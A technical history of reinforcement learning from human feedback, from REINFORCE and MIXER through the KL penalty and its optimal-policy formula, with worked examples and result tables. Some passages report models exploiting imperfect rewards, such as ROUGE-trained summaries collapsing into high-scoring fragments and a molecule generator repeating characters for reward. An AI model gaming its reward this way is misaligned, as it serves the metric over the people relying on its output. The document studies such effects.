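# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, from 2015 to 2026

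## Language models, pretraining and training by reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a language model, a program that writes text, to produce text that people judge to be good. In its standard form, people compare samples of the model's output, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher.

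RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), by 2026 RLHF had become one of several stages in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial pass over raw text. The method builds on two older ideas, that a model can learn language by predicting text and that a program can learn behaviour from rewards. Researchers mostly pursued these ideas separately until 2019.

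### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A common word ends up as one token and a rare one as several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

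Given some text, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. A program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its *T* tokens:

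$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a large body of existing text. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

A probability of 0.5 on the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network). It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The right answers are already in the text, so developers can train on a large part of the web without anyone labeling it.

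### What imitation leaves out

A model with a low loss has learned how documents continue, but that doesn't mean it will answer a person's question. Lambert notes that after "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, which is a reasonable prediction if the page is a quiz. Fortune (2022) described the same problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, saying that a customer who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back more phrases like the request.

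A pretrained model often has the knowledge a user wants but presents it in the wrong form. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

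A simple remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect examples of the answers they want and continue training the model on them with the same loss. Most recipes still begin with SFT, which turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, argued that a gap remains between this training objective and what developers want. The loss cannot separate a serious error from a trivial one, because it penalizes probability given to an invented fact as much as probability given to a harmless synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every example, including the poor ones. And during training the model always continues human text, whereas in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike anything in the training data. Lambert adds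 that SFT gives the model no examples of answers to avoid.

In the year after ChatGPT's release, researchers disagreed about how much this matters in practice. The paper *LIMA* (2023) argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small set of examples can then teach it the right style. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples change a model substantially and raise its scores on tests of chat. But he objects that these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities, and points out that Meta would not train its own chat models on so few examples. He has built many RLHF models himself and is hardly neutral, but the leading developers' practice has come to match his view.

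### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state picks an action and receives a reward. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and training changes it to increase the expected reward. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target.

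Generating text fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which already gives every possible token a probability. Wolfe explains in *The Story of RLHF* that this setting needs no separate rule for determining the next state, because it is just the old state with a token added. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token, and the model receives a reward only at that point, as one number for the whole reply. Stiennon and colleagues set up their summarisation experiments this way and did not discount later rewards.

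Many researchers treat the entire reply as a single action, because the reward covers the complete reply and the reply does not determine the next prompt. Treating each token as an action leads to the same arithmetic, since the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The starting point is a larger difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that learns a video game usually begins with random moves. GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10<sup>112</sup> strings of 24 tokens, and a policy that picked among them at random would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding. A pretrained policy writes sentences from the first step, so training by reward only has to shift probability among them. But as training increases the reward, the policy can drift away from the sensible language it learned in pretraining.

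### The REINFORCE update

Write *R*(*x*, *y*) for the reward of reply *y* to prompt *x*. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, *J*, which is the sum over all replies of their probability times their reward. Nobody can compute that sum directly, and the reward itself may be a count of matching words, a click or a person's opinion, none of which has a derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Ronald Williams published a way round both problems in 1992, under the name REINFORCE. It uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

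$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies that the model itself writes, so a few samples give an estimate of it. The reward enters only as a multiplier, which is why any source of scores will do, people included. For one sampled reply, with parameters θ and step size α, the update is:

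$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The number *b* is the baseline, usually roughly the average reward of recent samples. Replies with rewards above it become more likely, and replies with rewards below it become less likely. Subtracting *b* does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all replies always sum to 1 and the terms that contain *b* therefore cancel on average. It does make the update vary less from one sample to the next.

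In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible replies, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the two logits are the only parameters. The reward is 1 for B and 0 for A, so the expected reward, used as the baseline, is 0.3. If the model writes B, the gradient of B's log-probability is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B's logit and −0.7 for A's. The update multiplies this gradient by the reward minus the baseline, which is also 0.7. With a step size of 1, B's logit rises by 0.49 and A's falls by 0.49. A's logit was about 0.85 above B's and is now about 0.13 below it, so the softmax probability of B rises to about 0.53.

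If the model had written A, the multiplier would have been −0.3, and B's logit would still have risen, by 0.09. Without a baseline, a sample of A changes nothing at all:

| Sampled reply | Probability | Change in B's logit, no baseline | Change in B's logit, baseline 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.7 | 0 | +0.09 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.3 | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Average | | +0.21 | +0.21 |

The average is the same in both columns, but the variance with the baseline is about a third of the variance without it.

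Supervised fine-tuning also uses the gradient of the log-probability. A step on a human-written answer is the same update with the multiplier fixed at 1. In training by reward, the model writes the text, and the multiplier can vary in size and sign. A single reward covers the whole text, so if a 40-token summary contains one false claim and earns a low reward, plain REINFORCE lowers the probability of all 40 tokens. It takes many more samples to identify which tokens caused the low reward. Ranzato and colleagues brought REINFORCE to neural text generators in 2015 with the MIXER algorithm. The first RLHF language models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

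### Pretraining, then fine-tuning

In the same year as MIXER, Dai and Le (2015) at Google addressed the shortage of labelled data in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They wanted to classify documents with an LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. An LSTM that started from random values and trained on 25,000 labelled IMDB film reviews misclassified 13.50% of the test reviews, even after careful tuning. Training broke down when they made the network larger.

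They then trained the network on unlabelled text and used the resulting parameters as the starting point for the classifier, a step they called pretraining. Pretraining on next-word prediction cut the error to 7.64% (the paper's running text gives 8.98%). Pretraining the network as a "sequence autoencoder", which learns to reproduce a review it has been given, cut the error to 7.24%, just under the previous best of 7.42%. On a smaller set of one-sentence reviews, pretraining on next-word prediction raised the error to 21.7%, from 20.3% with no pretraining. The error fell to 16.7% when they used more text, pretraining an autoencoder on 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews.

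Dai and Le preferred the autoencoder on this evidence, and guessed that next-word prediction was too short-term a goal. The field adopted next-word prediction instead. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applied next-word pretraining to models that write text, such as translation models. These had an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. A decoder without its encoder is a language model, so both halves could start from pretrained language models.

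In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented the first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They named Dai and Le's work among its closest predecessors. They replaced the LSTM, which they thought limited prediction to a short range, with a Transformer, in which each position can draw directly on all the earlier ones. They pretrained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books, reaching a perplexity of 18.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and a value of 18.4 is about the uncertainty of a choice among 18 equally likely tokens. For each task they then added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole network, usually for three passes over the labelled examples.

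This gave the best published results on 9 of 12 tasks, including a gain of 8.9 percentage points on choosing the right ending for a short story. On one of the smallest datasets, with 2,490 examples, it scored 56%, below an earlier model's 61.7%. GPT-2 could do some tasks without fine-tuning, and with GPT-3 it became common to put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

Researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models to imitate labels, which suits tasks with a right answer. Those who trained text generators by reward worked on open-ended writing, which is harder, but they generally started from models trained on the task's own examples rather than on text at large. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined pretraining with training by reward in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where they trained GPT-2 against a reward model fitted to people's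 choices.

The parts of the method, and its later replacements, appeared in this order:

- 1992: Williams publishes REINFORCE.
- 2008: Knox and Stone's TAMER fits a model to a human trainer's scores of an agent's actions.
- 2015: Dai and Le pretrain a network on unlabelled text and fine-tune it on a task.
- 2015: Ranzato and colleagues train text generators on automatic scores.
- 2017: Jaques and colleagues penalise a reward-trained model for leaving its pretrained starting point.
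- 2017: Christiano and colleagues learn a reward from human comparisons, for Atari games and simulated robots.
- 2017: Schulman and colleagues publish PPO.
- 2018: Radford and colleagues present the first GPT.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues apply a learned reward, the penalty and PPO to GPT-2.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues train summarisers whose output labelers prefer to human-written summaries.
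- March 2022: Ouyang and colleagues publish InstructGPT, which combines SFT, a reward model and PPO.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, trained with nearly the same procedure.
- December 2022: Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces some human comparisons with a model's judgments.
- May 2023: Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model.
- Late 2024: Lambert and his co-workers on Tülu 3 coin the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", for rewards that come from checking answers.
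- January 2025: DeepSeek's R1 makes that approach popular for reasoning models.
- By 2026: Xiaomi, NVIDIA and DeepSeek train separate specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and merge their skills into one final model.

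## Training text generators on automatic scores, 2015 to 2017

REINFORCE can use any numerical reward, and in 2015 the easiest rewards to obtain were the automatic scores that researchers already used to grade translations and summaries. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained text generators directly on those scores in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Other groups soon applied the idea to conversation, longer summaries and a translation system that Google was building for production. The scores usually went up, but when the translation and summarisation groups asked people to read the output, raters saw no improvement in the translations and found summaries from a model trained on the score alone much harder to read.

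### Exposure bias and a mismatched loss

Ranzato and colleagues saw two faults in ordinary next-word training. One, which they named exposure bias, was that the model continues only human-written reference texts during training, but in use it continues its own text, so its errors accumulate.

An earlier remedy, Data as Demonstrator, replaced some of the reference words in the input with the model's own predictions but left the targets unchanged. This can teach the model errors such as repeating a word. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method trains the model to write "walk" again, because "walk" is the fifth word of the reference.

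The other fault was that the training loss measures one word at a time, whereas researchers judged the finished text, usually by its BLEU or ROUGE score. These scores have no useful gradient, so researchers could not use them directly as the loss, but REINFORCE needs only their values. REINFORCE also trains the model on text the model itself has written, which deals with exposure bias.

### BLEU and ROUGE

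Both scores compare a text with one or more human-written references by counting n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures precision, meaning the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> for runs of one to four words, and multiplies it by a penalty for outputs whose length *c* falls short of the reference length *r*:

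$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Lin presented ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, in the 2004 paper *ROUGE*. ROUGE-1 measures recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Papers usually report these scores multiplied by 100.

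Counting shared word sequences can miss a reversal of meaning, as one of Lin's examples shows. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman", so both get a ROUGE-2 score of one third although they report opposite events. ROUGE-L separates them, at 0.75 and 0.5. BLEU multiplies its scores for sequences of different lengths, and it gives both candidates zero because neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference. BLEU's designers meant it for a whole collection of sentences, and people who wanted a reward for each sentence had to modify it.

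Lin wanted an automatic substitute for human judges because even a simple manual evaluation at one large summarisation contest would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Lin tested ROUGE by correlating systems' average scores with the average marks that judges gave them for covering the right content. This is reasonable evidence for using ROUGE to rank systems by content, but it is little evidence of whether a particular summary reads well, and no evidence about summaries from a model trained to raise its ROUGE score.

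### MIXER

Ordinary training greatly narrows the choice of the next word. One of the models had a perplexity of 50 after it, whereas an untrained model's perplexity is close to the size of the vocabulary, here about 10,000 words. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with ordinary training and introduced REINFORCE from the end of each text backwards. They named the procedure MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce:

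1. Train on the reference texts with the ordinary loss for 20 to 25 passes over the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep the ordinary loss for all but the last two or three words of each text. The model writes those words itself, a program scores the result against the reference, and REINFORCE updates the model.
3. Give REINFORCE another two or three words for five more passes, and repeat until it covers the whole text.

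The reward was BLEU for translation and captioning, and ROUGE-2 for summarisation. A small linear model computed the baseline by predicting the reward from the network's internal state. The translation data were about 153,000 pairs of German and English sentences from TED talk subtitles. For summarisation, the model wrote a news article's headline from its first sentence.

| Task | Score | Ordinary training | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
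|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Image captioning | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved most of the same gain while keeping the word-level loss, so exposure bias was probably the larger problem there. In summarisation, it made results slightly worse, and they improved only with the new reward.

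These figures are for models that always picked the most likely next word. Systems of the period normally used beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step and is slower in proportion to their number. On two of the three tasks, MIXER without beam search beat the other methods with it. REINFORCE from a random start never converged in a reasonable time on any task. Training from random parameters also failed when REINFORCE was mixed with the ordinary loss but without the gradual schedule.

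The gains were partly specific to the score used in training. Headlines from the model trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for ordinary training and 9.32 for training on BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues took this as a reason to train on the score used in testing. It could equally be a warning that a higher score need not mean better headlines, since one would expect a general improvement to raise both scores. The paper contains no human ratings, and its sample outputs are mixed. For a story in which the Greek prime minister warned of bankruptcy unless the country took radical measures, MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures".

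### A critic for every token

With one reward for a whole text, REINFORCE needs many samples to find out which words helped. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to supply more detail. At each position *t* the critic estimates a value *Q<sub>t</sub>*(*a*) for every token *a* in the vocabulary. This is the score still to be gained, on average, if the model (the "actor") writes *a* next and then carries on as usual. The gradient then becomes a sum over all the possible tokens, with no need to rely on the one that the model happened to write:

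$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{a} Q_t(a)\,\nabla \pi(a \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right]$$

In the earlier example, reply A has probability 0.7 and reward 0, and reply B has probability 0.3 and reward 1. REINFORCE without a baseline moves B's logit by 0.70 when it samples B and by 0 when it samples A, which averages 0.21. An accurate critic removes this noise and gives an update of 0.21 every time. But a critic can also introduce bias. If it wrongly values B at 0.5, the update is 0.105 every time, and more samples will not correct it.

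The researchers gave the critic the reference translation as an extra input to make its predictions easier. They could do this because the critic is not used after training. They also divided the final score among the tokens, rewarding each token by the amount it raised the score of the text so far. The critic learned to predict this reward plus its own average estimate for the next position. Two untrained networks would not have given each other a useful training signal, so the researchers first trained the actor on reference text, then trained the critic on the actor's samples, and finally trained both together.

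On the same German–English data, Bahdanau and colleagues raised BLEU from 19.33 with ordinary training to 21.66 with the actor-critic method. REINFORCE with the critic's estimates as its baseline reached 22.24. The actor-critic method did best on a larger English–French set of more than 12 million examples, where it beat ordinary training by 1.5 points without beam search and 0.4 with it.

In one control run, they trained a pretrained model using REINFORCE with a simple baseline, without MIXER's gradual schedule. It reached 20.92, about the same as MIXER's 20.73. Their pretrained model started 1.6 points higher than MIXER's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the pretrained start mattered more than the schedule. Later RLHF also started from pretrained models, without the gradual schedule.

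The actor and critic could be trained together only if the critic learned from a slowly updated copy of itself. Without a penalty on extreme estimates, the critic sometimes gave very high values to tokens that the actor almost never wrote. The actor tended to become nearly certain of every choice, which made the gradient vanish. Adding some of the ordinary loss helped.

### Hand-written rewards for conversation

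A translation can at least be close to a reference, but a remark in conversation has countless good replies. Chatbots trained on next-word prediction tended to settle on the safest ones, such as "I don't know". Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote down what they thought made a good conversational turn and turned it into a formula with three parts:

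- Ease of answering, with a weight of 0.25. A separate model computes how likely each of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", would be after this turn. The less likely they are, the higher the reward.
- New information, with a weight of 0.25. The reward falls as a speaker's turn becomes more similar to the same speaker's previous turn.
- Coherence, with a weight of 0.5. The reward rises with the probability of the turn given the conversation so far, and with the probability of the preceding remark given the turn.

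They pretrained a model on about 80 million examples from film and television subtitles, then used a MIXER-style schedule to train it on the coherence measure alone. Finally, they had two simulated speakers talk to each other, at first for two turns and later for up to five, and trained the model on the total reward. This meant a reply could be rewarded for what it led to later in the conversation.

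Human judges compared the resulting model with one that had only ordinary training, but that generated a list of candidate replies and re-ranked them partly by how well each one predicted the preceding remark. For single replies, they preferred the new model only slightly more often, by 40% to 36%, with the rest ties. They found its replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%, and preferred it for whole simulated conversations by 72% to 12%. Training on a hand-written reward had therefore produced a model that people liked better. The re-ranking model had the higher BLEU score, 1.44 to 1.28, but the researchers had already rejected BLEU as a measure of conversation. However, the judges were reading exchanges between two programs, and nobody in these tests talked to the model.

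The formula also failed to prevent some repetition. It penalized repetition only between a speaker's consecutive turns, so a conversation could still repeat over a longer cycle. In one example, the speakers ask each other's name and age, answer "Daniel" and "Twelve", and then ask again. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and wrote that "ideally the system would instead receive real rewards from humans".

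### What human raters made of the gains

The largest test of BLEU as a reward took place at Google. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) first trained a translation model with the ordinary loss on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for about three more days. Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, they devised a substitute, GLEU. It counts the matching runs of one to four tokens, divides that count separately by the number of runs in the reference and the number in the output, and takes the smaller result. They used the average reward of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence as the baseline, and kept a small share of the ordinary loss to stabilize training.

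BLEU on the French test set rose from 38.95 to 39.92. On the German one it slipped from 24.67 to 24.60. The team then combined eight French models into one system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6:

| System, English to French | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
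| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why the rating did not rise with BLEU: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what people mean by quality. In the table, the first neural system scored 3.35 points higher than the phrase-based system on BLEU and 0.59 points higher on human rating. At that rate, another 0.81 points of BLEU should have added about 0.14 to the rating, which a test with 500 sentences might not detect, so the result doesn't prove that the extra BLEU was worthless. Still, the result led Google's team to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data. In those experiments, the models closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the languages.

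Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) got a much clearer answer in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. At Salesforce, they trained models to write summaries of several sentences, using about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. In each training step, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most likely word. The second summary's ROUGE-L score was the baseline for the first. They trained one version on this reward alone and another on a mixture of the reward and the ordinary loss. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

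| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote by far the least readable summaries, and raters also thought they captured less of what mattered in the article. The summaries tended to break into fragments towards the end. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, has two good sentences followed by "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the ordinary model's summary of the same article. Words can match the reference even if they don't form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

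The mixed version had the highest ratings of the three, but its lead over ordinary training was small and the paper gives no margin of error. The ordinary loss kept the sentences complete, but neither part of the mixed loss measured factual accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the same article describes Button as somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is wrong and makes no sense.

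Some researchers responded by looking for a better score. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reported leading results from training on the standard caption scores, found that those scores agreed poorly with human judgement, and proposed a new one, SPIDEr. Human raters preferred the captions from a model trained on it. But any score that measures resemblance to a reference is highest for a copy of the reference, so it cannot reward a summary for being better than the one a person wrote. It also requires a reference for every training example, and chat users do not supply ideal answers with their questions. *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (2019) took a more direct approach, training on ratings that people had already given to captions during an evaluation.

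Mixing in the ordinary loss has the same limitation, because it needs reference texts. Sequence Tutor, a 2017 method by Jaques and colleagues, used the pretrained model's probabilities instead.

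## Keeping the trained model close to the pretrained one

The groups that trained text generators on BLEU or ROUGE pretrained them first. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017, first posted in November 2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues objected that these groups used pretraining only as a starting point, and that reward training then overwrote what the model had learned from data. They gave as examples MIXER, the actor-critic method and the work of Li and colleagues on dialogue.

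Jaques and colleagues doubted that a hand-written reward could be complete, so they wanted to use it to correct particular faults and rely on what the model had learned from data for the rest. They kept a frozen copy of the pretrained model throughout training and penalised the policy when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. The copy can score anything the policy writes without reference texts.

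### KL divergence and the penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a policy π and a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, it is:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero if they give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the policy writes only some of the replies the reference model could write, and keeps them in their old proportions. If the reference model would produce one of those replies half the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If it would produce one about once in 22,000 attempts, the divergence is 10 nats.

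The formula averages over the policy's own replies, so it penalizes new text much more than lost variety. Suppose a policy keeps all its old replies but now puts 10% of its probability on one string that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts. Its divergence is about 1.75 nats, more than twice that of a policy that drops half the old replies.

Training then maximises the expected reward minus the divergence times a coefficient β:

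$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits up in the same way. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually add the reward *r* at the end of the reply and charge each token *y<sub>t</sub>* separately:

$$\text{penalty}_t = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

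If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.1, so with β = 0.1 the deduction from the reward is 0.11. If a token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the reward increases slightly. Lambert notes that the reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

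The penalty combines two terms, which later experiments separated. The term −log π is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The term log π<sub>ref</sub> rewards the policy for text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

### Melodies and molecules

Jaques and colleagues tested the idea on music. They pretrained an LSTM on melodies from 30,000 songs to write one note at a time, but its melodies wandered and often repeated the same note. They then wrote rules based on a counterpoint textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. The rules subtracted 100 points for repeating a note too often and added 3 for a melody whose highest or lowest note occurred only once.

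They compared three forms of Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible next note. The Q version added log π<sub>ref</sub> to the reward but no entropy bonus. The Ψ and G versions used the full KL penalty in different ways.

| Measure over 100,000 melodies | Pretrained only | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in overlong repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
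| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

They also trained a model on the rules alone. The frozen copy gave this model's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 1 in 38. Each step had 38 possible actions, so by the standard of the original data the model was playing at random. The three versions with a frozen copy kept a higher average log-probability through three million training steps.

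The researchers ran a listening test on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and collected 192 ratings, in which people compared two melodies at a time. Listeners preferred all three versions to the pretrained model (*p* < .001 for each). They also preferred Q and Ψ to G, but did not clearly favour either Q or Ψ, so the entropy bonus made no difference that they could hear. The test shows that the music rules improved the melodies, but it cannot show whether the frozen copy did too, because nobody rated melodies from a model trained on the rules alone.

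The second test used molecules written as strings of characters, in which "C" stands for carbon. The share of strings that described a possible molecule rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. Their score for resembling drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the model had shifted towards simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The researchers had already added penalties after seeing that the model could get a high reward by repeating "N" or writing a long row of C's. The KL penalty did little to prevent the shift towards carbon, because it has almost no effect on outputs that are already likely under the pretrained model.

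### The best possible policy

With the penalty in place, the policy that maximises *J* has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each reply by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities sum to 1. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward:

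$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Putting this expression into *J* cancels the reference model and leaves:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy. DPO later used this formula, rearranged to give the reward, to avoid needing a separate reward model.

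Take three replies with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79, and dividing by that total gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A smaller coefficient shifts almost everything to the third reply:

| Coefficient β | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Expected reward | KL divergence |
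|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Only the ratio of reward to coefficient matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. The formula also shows how much protection a given β provides. If a string of gibberish is 10<sup>40</sup> times less likely than a sensible reply under the reference model, it needs a reward 92β higher to become equally likely. With β = 0.1 that is 9.2 points, which a faulty reward function might well give.

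In practice, training only approaches this policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a small GPT-2 and a reward they could compute exactly. They estimated the best possible result by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy's reward was still well below the best possible for its divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

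### GPT-2 with and without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty on GPT-2 for three reasons. It kept the output varied, and it kept the policy close to the kind of text the reward model had been trained on. It also helped define the task, since labelers judged whether a story continuation was happy or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

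Choosing β was awkward, because two runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds could end at very different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the coefficient adjust itself:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

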